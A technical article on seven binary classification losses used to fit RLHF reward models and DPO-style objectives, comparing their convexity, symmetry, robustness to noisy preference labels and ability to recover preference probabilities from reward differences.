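# Seven classification losses for fitting reward models: convexity, symmetry and probability estimation

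## What are the seven losses, and how do they fit a reward model to preference labels?

A reward model is a function that gives each of a language model's responses a number, called its reward, which is higher for responses that people like better. Nobody knows how to write such a function by hand, so developers learn it from comparisons in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then train the language model further to increase the learned reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

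Learning the reward means finding numbers that agree with the raters' picks as often as possible. The number of agreements is hard to maximise directly, so training minimises a loss function instead. The seven compared here are the logistic, hinge, squared, exponential, sigmoid, unhinged and ramp losses. They all come from binary classification, the problem of sorting inputs into two classes. They differ in how easy they are to minimise and how much wrong labels affect them. They also differ in whether the fitted rewards can be used to estimate how often raters prefer one response to another, or only which one they usually prefer.

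### From a labelled pair to a classification problem

A rater compares two responses, a1 and a2, to the same prompt. The label y is +1 if the rater prefers a1 and -1 if the rater prefers a2. Most of the literature leaves out ties. The reward model r scores each response separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design, in which r is a language model with a small linear layer on top. This layer turns the network's final hidden state, its internal summary of the prompt and response, into a single number. The formulas can omit the prompt because both responses share it.

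The reward difference d = r(a1) - r(a2) is a score for the claim that a1 is the preferred response. A positive d predicts the label +1 and a negative d predicts -1. This is binary classification with the pair as the input, as *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sets out, so a reward model can be fitted with any binary classification loss.

The loss is a function of the margin, z = y d, which is positive when the prediction agrees with the label. Suppose r(a1) = 1.5 and r(a2) = 0.5, so that d = 1. The margin is then 1 if the rater picks a1 and -1 if the rater picks a2. Listing the two responses in the opposite order flips both the label and the sign of d, so the margin stays the same. A dataset can therefore store each example as a chosen and a rejected response, and the margin is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one.

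A general classifier could give the pair any score g(a1, a2), but a reward model must compute the score from two separate rewards. Tang and colleagues attribute this restriction to the later step in which RLHF maximises a reward, which requires a number for each response. Rewards always put the responses in a single order, so if majorities of raters prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no reward model can agree with all three.

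The zero-one loss equals 1 when z is zero or negative and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) points out that minimising this average is computationally intractable for many classes of functions. Gradient descent on a neural network can't minimise it either, because the loss is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. Training therefore minimises the average of a surrogate loss l(z) over the dataset. The expected value of l(z) over pairs and labels is called the risk.

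Raters disagree, and much of the theory concerns what a loss does about that. If a1 wins with probability p each time someone labels the pair, then the expected loss on this one pair is the conditional risk,

C(d) = p l(d) + (1 - p) l(-d).

The risk is the average of these conditional risks over all pairs. If d could be chosen independently for each pair, minimising C(d) for each pair would minimise the risk. Most textbook results about classification losses assume this freedom. Reward models don't fully have it, because for any three responses A, B and C, the difference in reward between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

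### The Bradley-Terry model and the usual objective

The standard way to fit a reward model starts from an assumption about p. Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 that each item in a set has a positive strength s, and that item 1 beats item 2 with probability s1 / (s1 + s2). Writing each strength as s = exp(r) and dividing through by s1 gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r1 - r2))),

which is the logistic function of the difference of two true rewards. With a difference of 0 the two responses win equally often. A difference of 1 gives the better response 73% of the comparisons, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Only differences matter, as Lambert notes: adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities.

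Maximum likelihood supplies the loss. Under the model, the probability of the label that the rater actually gave is 1 / (1 + exp(-z)), whichever label it was, because the two probabilities for d and -d sum to one. Maximising the likelihood of the dataset is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm of this quantity, and the negative logarithm is log(1 + exp(-z)). So the usual reward-model objective is the logistic loss on the reward difference. (Some papers write it as minus the log of a sigmoid, others in the form with log(1 + exp). They are the same function.)

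Suppose 70% of raters prefer a1. At d = 1, the conditional risk under the logistic loss is 0.7 × 0.313 + 0.3 × 1.313, or about 0.613. The minimum is about 0.611, at d = log(0.7/0.3), or roughly 0.85. Applying the logistic function to this d gives 0.70, the share of raters who prefer a1.

The reduction to classification does not require the Bradley-Terry model, though. Tang and colleagues assume nothing about where p comes from, and they treat the logistic loss as one member of a family of losses.

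### The seven formulas

The table gives each loss, its value at four margins, and its slope at zero.

| Loss | l(z) | z = -2 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 | Slope at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(-z)) | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 | -1/2 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 - z) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Squared | (z - 1)^2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 | -2 |
| Exponential | exp(-z) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 | -1 |
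| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(z)) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 | -1/4 |
| Unhinged | 1 - z | 3 | 1 | 0 | -2 | -1 |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, 1/2 - z/2)) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | -1/2 |

At a margin of 3, where the reward model is confidently right, the logistic, exponential and sigmoid losses are almost identical. At large negative margins, where the model badly misorders the pair, the exponential loss grows exponentially, the logistic loss approaches a straight line of slope -1, and the sigmoid loss levels off just below 1. All three keep falling toward zero as the margin grows, without reaching it, so if every rater agrees about a pair, a larger reward difference always lowers the loss.

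The hinge loss falls in a straight line until z = 1 and is zero from there on, so a pair that the model already orders correctly by a margin of at least 1 has no further influence on training. The unhinged loss continues the same line past z = 1, so it is negative for margins above 1 and has no lower bound. The ramp loss is 1 for margins of -1 or less, 0 for margins of 1 or more, and a straight line in between.

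The squared loss is unusual because it rises again past z = 1, so a margin of 3 produces a loss of 4, the same as a margin of -1. Larger margins are normally better for a classifier, but the squared loss treats the task as regression. It fits the reward difference to the label itself, +1 or -1, and counts an overshoot as an error.

In gradient descent, the size of the loss's slope at a pair's margin z determines how strongly that pair affects the rewards. At z = -2, the slope has size 7.4 for the exponential loss, 6 for the squared, 1 for the hinge and unhinged, 0.88 for the logistic, about 0.1 for the sigmoid and zero for the ramp. Depending on the loss, a pair that the model gets badly wrong can therefore be the most influential example in the dataset or have no influence. Strong influence is useful if the model is at fault but harmful if the label is.

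The hinge, squared and exponential losses lie on or above the zero-one loss at every margin. *Deep learning* (2021) notes that the risk under such a loss is therefore an upper bound on the error rate. The logistic loss has this property when divided by log 2, and the sigmoid and ramp losses have it when doubled. No rescaling gives the unhinged loss this property, because it is negative at margins where the zero-one loss is zero.

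### Three properties

A loss is convex if its slope never decreases as z grows. The conditional risk, as a function of d, then has no local minimum apart from the global one. A loss is symmetric if l(z) + l(-z) equals the same constant K for every z, which matters when some labels are wrong. A loss is a class-probability-estimation (CPE) loss if we can compute p from the score that minimises the conditional risk, as in the 70% majority example above.

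A loss l is called symmetric here if l(z) + l(-z) is constant. The squared loss is not symmetric in this sense, because the sum is 2 + 2z^2, even though its graph has mirror symmetry about z = 1. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, warn that other authors use the term in yet another sense.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, classify the seven losses as follows.

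| Loss | Convex | Symmetric | CPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hinge | Yes | No | No |
| Squared | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exponential | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sigmoid | No | Yes | No |
| Unhinged | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ramp | No | Yes | No |

Their table adapts an earlier one by Charoenphakdee and colleagues. The earlier table omits the exponential loss but includes the zero-one loss and the Savage loss, which is used in boosting. No loss has a yes in every column. Only the unhinged loss is both convex and symmetric, and none of the symmetric losses here is a CPE loss. Later sections prove these entries and qualify some of them.

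### Classification calibration

All seven losses share a fourth property, classification calibration, which a loss needs to be worth considering. A loss has this property if minimising its conditional risk on each pair, with no constraint on the score, gives a score with the sign of 2p - 1, so that the response most raters prefer gets the higher score.

The formal definition, from Bartlett and colleagues, also covers losses whose minimum lies at infinity. It compares the lowest value the conditional risk can approach over all scores d with the lowest value it can approach when d is zero or has the wrong sign. The loss is calibrated if the second value is strictly larger for every p other than one half. For the exponential loss, the first value is 2 times the square root of p(1 - p), reached at d = (1/2) log(p / (1 - p)), and the second is 1, reached at d = 0. The first value is below 1 whenever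 p is not one half, so the exponential loss is calibrated. When p = 0.7, for example, the two values are about 0.917 and 1.

*Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014) states that minimizing the conditional risk of a convex loss gives d the correct sign if and only if the loss is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. The slope of the conditional risk at d = 0 is (2p - 1) l'(0), which is negative when p is above one half and l'(0) is negative. A convex function with a negative slope at zero is higher everywhere to the left of zero, so its lowest values must lie to the right, where d has the correct sign. The case of p below one half is the mirror image.

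The loss must be differentiable at zero. Shifting the hinge loss left to put its kink at the origin gives max(0, -z). A score of d = 0 then gives zero loss for both labels, so a reward model can minimise the risk by giving every response the same reward. The actual hinge loss avoids this problem because its kink is at z = 1.

The slopes in the table of formulas settle the matter for the logistic, hinge, squared and exponential losses. The unhinged loss passes the same test, but Bartlett and colleagues state their theory for nonnegative losses, so it is safer to treat it together with the sigmoid and ramp losses, to which the convex test does not apply. For these three, Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that a symmetric loss which never increases and has a negative slope at zero is calibrated. The argument is short. Replacing l(-d) by K - l(d) turns the conditional risk into

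C(d) = (2p - 1) l(d) + (1 - p) K.

When p is above 1/2, a lower l(d) means a lower conditional risk. The sigmoid and ramp losses are below 1/2 when d is positive and at least 1/2 otherwise. The unhinged loss is below 1 when d is positive and at least 1 otherwise. All seven losses therefore pass.

### What the fitted reward is for

In RLHF the next step is to train the language model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses, to maximise its expected reward minus β times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy π0, the model from which training started. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a)/π0(a)) over the policy's own responses, and penalising it keeps the policy near π0. The best policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π0(a) exp(r(a)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(a) = β log(π(a)/π0(a)) plus a constant, which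 cancels in any reward difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore replaces r(a) in the loss with β log(π(a)/π0(a)) and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. Tang and colleagues show that the same substitution works for other losses, in that the policy that exactly minimises the new loss is also the best RLHF policy for a reward that exactly minimises the original loss. They also find that the two methods generally regularise the policy differently during training.

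Margins on this scale can be small. With β = 0.1, a policy that doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one has a margin of only 0.14. The hinge and squared losses reach their minimum at a margin of 1, which requires the ratio of the two probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000.

Several of the seven losses are already used in this form under other names. DPO uses the logistic loss, identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss plus a separate supervised term. Robust preference optimization (ROPO) combines the logistic loss with a sigmoid loss, which has fourteen times the weight of the logistic term in the setting that Nishimori and colleagues took from the original ROPO paper. Their own method, SymPO, accepts any symmetric loss, and they tested it on language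 models with the sigmoid and ramp losses.

Fitting scores to pairwise comparisons is also older than language models. Researchers in web search and recommendation applied classification losses to differences of scores too, in order to rank documents. RankSVM used the hinge loss, RankNet used the logistic loss with a neural network, and RankBoost used the exponential loss. Tang and colleagues could list no counterpart for the exponential loss among the preference methods of 2024.

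## Which losses are convex, and what does convexity guarantee?

A loss is convex if the line segment joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Equivalently, its slope never decreases, so its second derivative is never negative where it exists. Five of the seven losses are convex.

The second derivative of the logistic loss is s(z)(1 - s(z)), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-z)) is the logistic function. It is positive for every z and peaks at 1/4 when z = 0. The second derivative of the exponential loss is exp(-z), which is also always positive, and that of the squared loss is 2. The unhinged loss is a straight line, so its second derivative is zero and it is convex but not strictly convex.

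The hinge loss has a kink at z = 1, so showing that it is convex takes a different argument. It is the larger of two straight lines, 1 - z and 0. Halfway between two margins, each line equals the average of its values at those margins, and neither value is above the hinge loss there. So the hinge loss at the midpoint is at most the average of the hinge losses at the two margins. The same reasoning works for any other point in between, using a weighted average.

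The second derivative of the sigmoid loss is s(z)(1 - s(z))(2s(z) - 1), which is negative for every negative z, so the loss is concave on exactly the pairs that the model misorders. The ramp loss is not convex either, because near its upper corner it lies above a line joining two of its points. It is 1 at z = -3 and 0 at z = 1, so the line between these points has height 1/2 at z = -1, where the loss is still 1.

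No change to these two formulas could make them convex while keeping them bounded. If a convex loss has a negative slope at some margin, its slope is at least as steep everywhere to the left, so the loss rises without limit. A bounded loss that decreases anywhere can't be convex. (This also excludes the Savage loss, 1 / (1 + exp(z))^2, which Tang and colleagues list among their convex losses although it stays between 0 and 1.)

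### From one reward difference to a whole network

Convexity in the margin is a fact about the loss alone. Whether the training problem is convex also depends on what training adjusts.

For a single pair where d can take any value, the conditional risk is a weighted sum of l(d) and l(-d). It is therefore convex whenever l is, and gradient descent can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. The sigmoid loss also avoids this problem, because its conditional risk keeps falling as d moves in the direction that most raters prefer. With the ramp loss, gradient descent can get stuck because the conditional risk is flat outside the range from -1 to 1, so a pair that starts at d = -3 stays there.

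The guarantee becomes more useful when many pairs share the same weights. If a developer freezes the language model and trains only the final linear layer, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the reward difference is a linear function of the weights. A convex function of a linear function is convex, and so is an average of convex functions, so the whole training loss is convex in the weights. With suitably small steps, gradient descent approaches the lowest possible training loss from any starting point. The unhinged loss is an exception because it is linear in the weights and normally has no lowest value, so it needs a limit or a penalty on the size of the weights.

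The same holds if every response has its own free reward, or if a policy has a free logit (the number that the softmax function turns into a probability) for every response. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that its squared loss has a single minimum. The normalising constant cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so the loss is a quadratic function of the logits. The loss is flat only in the direction that adds the same constant to every logit, which leaves the policy unchanged. The proof assumes that the policy, the reference policy and the source of the compared responses all give positive probability to the same responses.

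Training with a non-convex loss can stop at a poor local minimum, as a small example shows. Let the reward be a weight w times one feature of the response. In one labelled pair the chosen response has 10 more units of the feature than the rejected one, and in two other pairs it has 1 unit fewer. The margins are 10w, -w and -w, so a negative w orders two of the three pairs correctly. The total sigmoid loss approaches its lowest value, 1, as w goes to minus infinity. But at w = 0 the pair with the large feature difference dominates the gradient, so training from there increases w and stops at about 0.29, with a total loss of about 1.20 and two pairs in the wrong order.

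The logistic loss has one minimum on the same data, at about w = 0.21, and gradient descent finds it from any starting point. That solution also misorders two of the three pairs. Convexity guarantees that training can reach the lowest value of the surrogate loss, but the solution there may not have the fewest errors.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard bound for the logistic loss. If the logistic risk is within x of the lowest that any predictor could achieve, the accuracy is within the square root of 2x of the best achievable. With an excess risk of 0.005, for example, accuracy is at most 10 percentage points below the best. "Any predictor" includes those that score pairs without giving each response its own reward, so in the example above the excess risk stays large however long training runs.

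Developers usually train the whole network, which makes the reward difference nonlinear in the weights. The loss can then be non-convex in the weights, even with only two of them. Suppose the reward is uv times a feature, and in a single pair the chosen response has one more unit of that feature than the rejected one. The squared loss is (uv - 1)^2, which is zero at u = v = 1 and at u = v = -1, but 1 at their midpoint, u = v = 0. The gradient is also zero there, so training that starts at the midpoint never changes the weights.

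Training a full network is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum with any of the seven losses, but a loss's convexity still affects how much each pair counts.

### Gradients on wrong and right pairs

The table compares a pair that the model misorders badly, at z = -5, with one that it orders correctly by the same amount.

| Loss | Slope at z = -5 | Slope at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | -0.993 | -0.007 |
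| Hinge | -1 | 0 |
| Squared | -12 | 8 |
| Exponential | -148 | -0.007 |
| Sigmoid | -0.007 | -0.007 |
| Unhinged | -1 | -1 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 |

Under the exponential loss, a pair at z = -5 has as much influence as 148 pairs at z = 0. Under the logistic loss it has as much influence as about two pairs at z = 0, and under the hinge loss as much as one. Under the sigmoid loss it has about 1/38 of the influence of a pair at z = 0, and under the ramp loss it has none. A convex loss can't give a badly wrong pair less influence than an undecided one (z = 0), because its slope never gets shallower as z falls below 0.

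When the label on a hard pair is right and the model is wrong, the logistic and hinge losses still produce a gradient of nearly maximum size. The sigmoid and ramp losses produce little or no gradient from such a pair, so the model can learn to rank it correctly only if training on other pairs changes the shared weights in the right direction.

If instead the model is right, with d = 5, and the rater pressed the wrong button, the margin is again -5, and the convex losses apply the same gradient, this time undoing something the model had learned correctly. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) proves that no convex CPE loss is robust to label noise.

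The unhinged loss gives every pair the same weight throughout training, including pairs the model still ranks wrongly. With a linear reward on fixed features, training therefore always moves the parameters in the same direction, the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses.

The starting point matters most for the ramp and sigmoid losses. If a randomly initialised reward model gives differences spread between -10 and 10, most pairs start on the flat parts of the ramp, and training barely progresses. Starting with small rewards avoids this, since all seven losses have a nonzero slope at zero. DPO and its relatives start at zero automatically, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference policy and every margin is therefore zero.

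### Pairs that always get the same label

If every rater prefers a1, the conditional risk is l(d). The squared and hinge losses then reach their minimum at d = 1, but the logistic and exponential losses keep falling as d grows, so they never reach a minimum. All four losses are convex, which guarantees that any local minimum is global, but not that a minimum exists at a finite d.

Gradient descent drives d toward infinity slowly, because the slope of the logistic loss shrinks as d grows. If training adjusts d directly in small steps from zero, reaching d = 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching d = 5. The divergence may be hard to notice in a short training run.

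Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a basic weakness of DPO. The best RLHF policy multiplies the reference policy's probability ratio for the two responses by exp(d/β). If d is infinite, the policy gives the losing response probability zero, whatever β is, so the KL penalty has no effect on this pair.

Small samples often make preferences look unanimous, though truly unanimous preferences may be rare. A response that 80% of raters prefer will win three out of three comparisons about half the time. With one label per pair, as is common, every pair looks unanimous. A policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately would then rule out every response that lost its comparison.

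To avoid this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider objectives in which the policy maximises the average of some increasing function of its win probability, minus the KL penalty. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to using the log-odds, log(p / (1 - p)). This function is unbounded and rewards a rise in the win probability from 98% to 99% about as much as one from 50% to 67%. IPO uses the win probability itself. Each response's reward is then its average chance of beating a response from the comparison data, which lies between 0 and 1. The best policy can change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most exp(1/β). This limit is 2.7 for β = 1, but about 22,000 for β = 0.1, where the guarantee means little. Minimising a squared loss on the labelled pairs gives the same policy.

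The argument applies less strongly to a separately trained reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that such models usually underfit and that developers regularise them, so their rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still works during policy training. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection, though stopping training early can replace some of it.

IPO also controls less than its description suggests. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss limits the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, not how far each probability moves from the reference policy. Both probabilities can fall together while the ratio stays at its target value. Wills and colleagues make the same observation about DPO.

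### Generalized Preference Optimization

DPO and IPO differ in their loss, and Tang and colleagues treat that choice as a dial. Their Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO) takes any convex function f with a negative slope at zero and minimises the average of f(βρ). Here βρ is the margin, computed from the policy as in DPO. Near the start of training ρ is small, and a second-order expansion gives

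f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f'(0) βρ + (1/2) f''(0) β^2 ρ^2.

The linear term moves probability toward the chosen response. The quadratic term pulls the policy back toward the reference, and convexity ensures that it never moves the policy away. The strength of the quadratic term relative to the linear term is β times |f''(0)/f'(0)|. The factor |f''(0)/f'(0)| is 1 for the squared and exponential losses, 1/2 for the logistic loss, and 0 for the hinge, unhinged and sigmoid losses. The sigmoid loss is therefore approximately linear near the reference policy.

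This approximation is a poor guide once the policy has moved. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with large β, the squared loss kept the KL divergence lowest, the hinge loss came next, and the logistic and exponential losses regularised least. Ranking the losses by curvature at zero would instead tie the exponential loss with the squared loss and put the hinge loss last. The measured order better fits how the losses behave at large margins. There, the squared loss reduces the margin, the hinge loss has zero gradient, and the other two keep increasing the margin with a shrinking gradient. Tang and colleagues also give an example with three responses that are always ranked in the same order in the data. For any β, the logistic and exponential losses keep raising the probability of the best response, while the squared and hinge losses limit how far the policy moves.

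The quadratic penalty that pulls the policy toward the reference averages ρ^2 over the responses in the dataset, so the policy can drift on responses that the dataset lacks. The gradient of the KL divergence has the same form as this penalty's gradient, but averages over responses that the current policy generates. In a toy example, Tang and colleagues used a reference made of three bell curves and a policy that was a shifted copy of it, with the size of the shift as the only parameter. The penalty is convex in ρ but was not convex in this parameter, and it had several local minima, some of them far from the reference.

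For a more realistic comparison, Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with six losses and many values of β, and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. All six losses reached a similar peak performance at a similar KL divergence. The squared loss and a truncated version of it performed best at β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. In a second test, with Google's PaLM-2 model judging 2,000 summaries, the choice of β again mattered more than the choice of loss. This suggests that a well-chosen β addresses much of the concern about unanimous pairs, though it doesn't refute it. Tang and colleagues expect the logistic loss to behave reasonably in practice, since real preferences are almost never deterministic.

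### Preference optimisation without convexity

GPO assumes that the loss is convex. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the theory behind DPO doesn't need convexity. That theory combines a model of how people choose with a strictly proper loss, which is a loss on probability estimates whose expected value is lowest only when the estimate equals the true probability.

Their choice model is more general than Bradley-Terry. Raters may abstain, and the probability of choosing a1 over a2 is F(u(a1) - u(a2)), where u gives each response a value and F is any strictly increasing function with F(z) + F(-z) at most 1. To derive this form, Zhou and colleagues make substantial assumptions. They assume that people's choices between lotteries over responses are weighted averages of their choices between the responses, along with rules about which pairs raters never abstain on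 and a monotonicity condition: if a1 beats a2 by more than b1 beats b2, and a2 beats a3 by more than b2 beats b3, then a1 beats a3 by at least as much as b1 beats b3. The model still puts every response on a single scale, so it excludes cycles of majority preference, as Bradley-Terry does.

The main theorem applies to a training loss of the form ψ(-d), where d is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. For any strictly increasing ψ, and any strictly increasing function that turns scores into probabilities, there is a strictly proper loss with ψ as one of its two halves, where one half applies when a1 wins and the other when a2 wins. The theorem doesn't require ψ to be convex. Of the seven losses, the logistic, exponential, sigmoid and unhinged losses have a strictly increasing ψ. The hinge and ramp losses don't, because they have flat stretches, and neither does the squared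 loss, because it rises again past z = 1.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because the proof matches ψ to one half of the proper loss and then constructs the other half to fit. Take the sigmoid loss, and let p be the true probability that a1 wins and q the model's probability that a2 wins. When the label favours a1, the loss is q. When it favours a2, the constructed loss is q - log q. The expected loss is then q - (1 - p) log q, which is lowest when q equals 1 - p, the true probability that a2 wins. But training with the sigmoid loss applies the same formula to both labels, so the loss when a2 wins is 1 - q. The expected loss is then linear in q and lowest at 0 or 1, so training doesn't recover the true probability. Zhou and colleagues show that a non-convex loss can be part of a sound probability-estimation loss, but leave open whether training on the non-convex loss alone recovers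 the probabilities.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a non-convex version of the exponential loss, which follows exp(-z) as z falls to a chosen margin and then levels off below a ceiling a. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for 200 steps of 8 pairs each and compared its responses with those of a model trained on the plain exponential loss. The non-convex version won 53.0% of comparisons with a = 3, 54.5% with a = 6 and 44.6% with a = 10, averaged over two runs. They draw no firm conclusion from these results. The baseline is also the convex loss with the most extreme gradients, though they capped the size of each update.

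When a developer trains only a linear layer on fixed features, choosing a non-convex loss gives up a guarantee against poor local minima. The sigmoid example above ended at one that a better starting point would have avoided. A full network lacks that guarantee even with a convex loss, and the available evidence doesn't show that non-convex losses are harder to train. Nishimori and colleagues trained a small image network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to give larger digits higher rewards. Before they flipped any labels, the ramp loss ordered 92.2% of test pairs correctly and the sigmoid loss 91.2%, compared with 89.8% for the logistic loss and 89.4% for the hinge loss. The unhinged loss, which is convex, ordered only 77.7% correctly. Its constant gradient is a plausible reason, though the experiment didn't test that.

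## Which losses let a preference probability be read from the score?

To order two responses, a reward model only has to get the sign of the reward difference d right. Estimating the proportion p of raters who would prefer the first response is harder, because p must also be recoverable from the size of d. Whether it is depends on the loss, which is easiest to see with a single pair whose d can take any value.

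### Losses on probabilities

Suppose first that a model directly outputs q, its estimate of the probability that a1 wins. The loss is L1(q) if a1 wins and L2(q) if a2 wins. If the true probability that a1 wins is p, the expected loss is p L1(q) + (1 - p) L2(q). The loss is proper if q = p minimises this expected loss for every p, and strictly proper if q = p is always the only minimiser.

Two common strictly proper losses are the log loss, which is -log q when a1 wins and -log(1 - q) when a2 wins, and the Brier score, which is (1 - q)^2 when a1 wins and q^2 when a2 wins. The expected Brier score has derivative 2(q - p), which is negative below p and positive above it, so its only minimum is at q = p. The absolute error, which is 1 - q when a1 wins and q when a2 wins, is not strictly proper. With p = 0.8 its expected value is 0.8 - 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 1, so a model trained on it would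 assign probability 1 to a1 even though a fifth of raters prefer a2.

A reward difference can be any real number, so it must be converted to a probability. A link ψ is an increasing, invertible function that turns a probability into a score, and its inverse turns the score back into a probability. Formally, a CPE loss is a strictly proper composite loss, meaning a strictly proper loss applied to the probability that the inverse link gives. For example, the logistic loss is the log loss with the log-odds, log(p / (1 - p)), as its link and the logistic function as its inverse link.

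### The minimisers of four losses

The link of a margin loss l maps each preference probability p to the score d that minimises the conditional risk C(d) = p l(d) + (1 - p) l(-d).

For the logistic loss, the derivative of C is -p(1 - s(d)) + (1 - p)s(d), where s is the logistic function, and this simplifies to s(d) - p. It is zero when s(d) = p, which means d = log(p / (1 - p)).

For the exponential loss, the derivative is -p exp(-d) + (1 - p) exp(d). Setting it to zero gives exp(2d) = p / (1 - p), so d is half the log-odds.

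For the squared loss, C(d) = p(d - 1)^2 + (1 - p)(d + 1)^2. Its derivative, 2d - 2(2p - 1), is zero at d = 2p - 1.

The hinge loss has kinks, so its conditional risk has to be taken in pieces. Between -1 and 1, C(d) = 1 - (2p - 1)d, a straight line that falls if p is above one half. Beyond d = 1 the loss for the label +1 is zero and only (1 - p)(1 + d) remains, which rises. The minimum is therefore at the corner, d = 1. If p is below one half, the minimum is at d = -1, so d = sign(2p - 1). (If p is exactly one half, every d from -1 to 1 does equally well, and if p = 1, so does every d of at least 1.)

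| Loss | Minimiser | p = 0.8 | p = 0.6 | Inverse link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(p / (1 - p)) | 1.386 | 0.405 | 1 / (1 + exp(-d)) |
| Exponential | (1/2) log(p / (1 - p)) | 0.693 | 0.203 | 1 / (1 + exp(-2d)) |
| Squared | 2p - 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | (d + 1) / 2 |
| Hinge | sign(2p - 1) | 1 | 1 | None |

The first three inverse links return 0.8 and 0.6 from the scores in their rows. The hinge loss gives a score of 1 in both cases, so no function of the score can return both probabilities.

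The inverse link has to match the loss. If a developer trains with the exponential loss and then applies the logistic function to the score of 0.693, the result is 0.67 instead of 0.8. The same function turns the squared loss's score of 0.6 into 0.65. The responses are still in the right order, but the probabilities are too close to 0.5.

### A test for any margin loss

Reid and Williamson give a formula that finds the inverse link without solving for the minimiser. At the minimum, p l'(d) = (1 - p) l'(-d). Rearranging gives

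p = l'(-d) / (l'(-d) + l'(d)).

A differentiable margin loss φ is proper composite exactly when the function p(d) = φ′(−d) / (φ′(−d) + φ′(d)) is the inverse of a link, where d is the difference between the two responses' scores. No other link gives consistent probabilities for that loss. Swapping the responses changes d to −d and p to 1 − p, as it should for a preference, so a score difference of zero always means a probability of one half.

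The hinge loss has slope -1 at both d and -d when d is between -1 and 1, so the formula returns one half for every d in that range. Outside the range, it jumps to 0 or 1. Symmetric losses don't let a preference probability be read from the score either, because their slopes at d and -d are equal wherever they are differentiable.

Reid and Williamson smooth the corner of the hinge loss with (1/α) log(1 + exp(α(1 - z))), which approaches the hinge loss as α grows. (They write the limit as α going to zero, which appears to be a slip.) As α grows, the probability becomes harder to read from the score. With α = 10, the minimisers for p = 0.6 and p = 0.8 are about 0.93 and 1.11, so the probabilities can still be recovered. With α = 100 they are 0.993 and 1.011, and a reward model would have to fit its scores to within about a hundredth to distinguish a narrow majority from a large one.

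One way to estimate probabilities after training with the hinge loss is to fit a logistic regression to the scores. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, trace this approach to work on support vector machines in the late 1990s. The regression cannot distinguish pairs with the same score difference, d. If half of the pairs have p = 0.8, half have p = 0.6, and training gives all of them d = 1, the regression assigns 0.7 to every pair. Real training rarely reaches the exact minimiser, so the scores may still vary with p, but the hinge loss does not ensure this.

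Classification calibration only ensures that the score falls on the correct side of the point that represents p = 1/2. Reid and Williamson extend the definition to any threshold c between 0 and 1, and prove that a loss on probabilities is strictly proper exactly when it is calibrated at every c. Being able to recover p therefore means being able to tell whether more than 70% of raters prefer a1, for example, as reliably as whether more than half do.

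### The same proper loss with different links

Convexity depends on both the proper loss and the link. Reid and Williamson describe a differentiable proper loss by a nonnegative weight function w, where the derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is (q - p) w(q). The weight is 2 everywhere for the Brier score, 1 / (q(1 - q)) for the log loss, and 1 / (2(q(1 - q))^(3/2)) for the proper loss inside the exponential loss. The weight at q = 0.99 is about 25 times the weight at q = 0.5 for the log loss, and about 127 times for the exponential loss.

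When the model outputs a score d instead of q, the derivative with respect to d is (q - p) ρ(q), where ρ(q) = w(q) / ψ'(q). If the composite loss is strictly proper and ρ is positive, this derivative changes sign only at q = p, so gradient descent on a single pair can't get trapped in a wrong local minimum, even if the loss isn't convex.

The condition for convexity follows from the slopes for the two labels. If a1 wins, the slope is -(1 - q) ρ(q), and if a2 wins, it is q ρ(q). Both must never decrease as d, and with it q, grows. So (1 - q) ρ(q) must never increase and q ρ(q) must never decrease. Reid and Williamson write this as

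-1/q ≤ w'(q)/w(q) - ψ''(q)/ψ'(q) ≤ 1/(1 - q)

for every q between 0 and 1.

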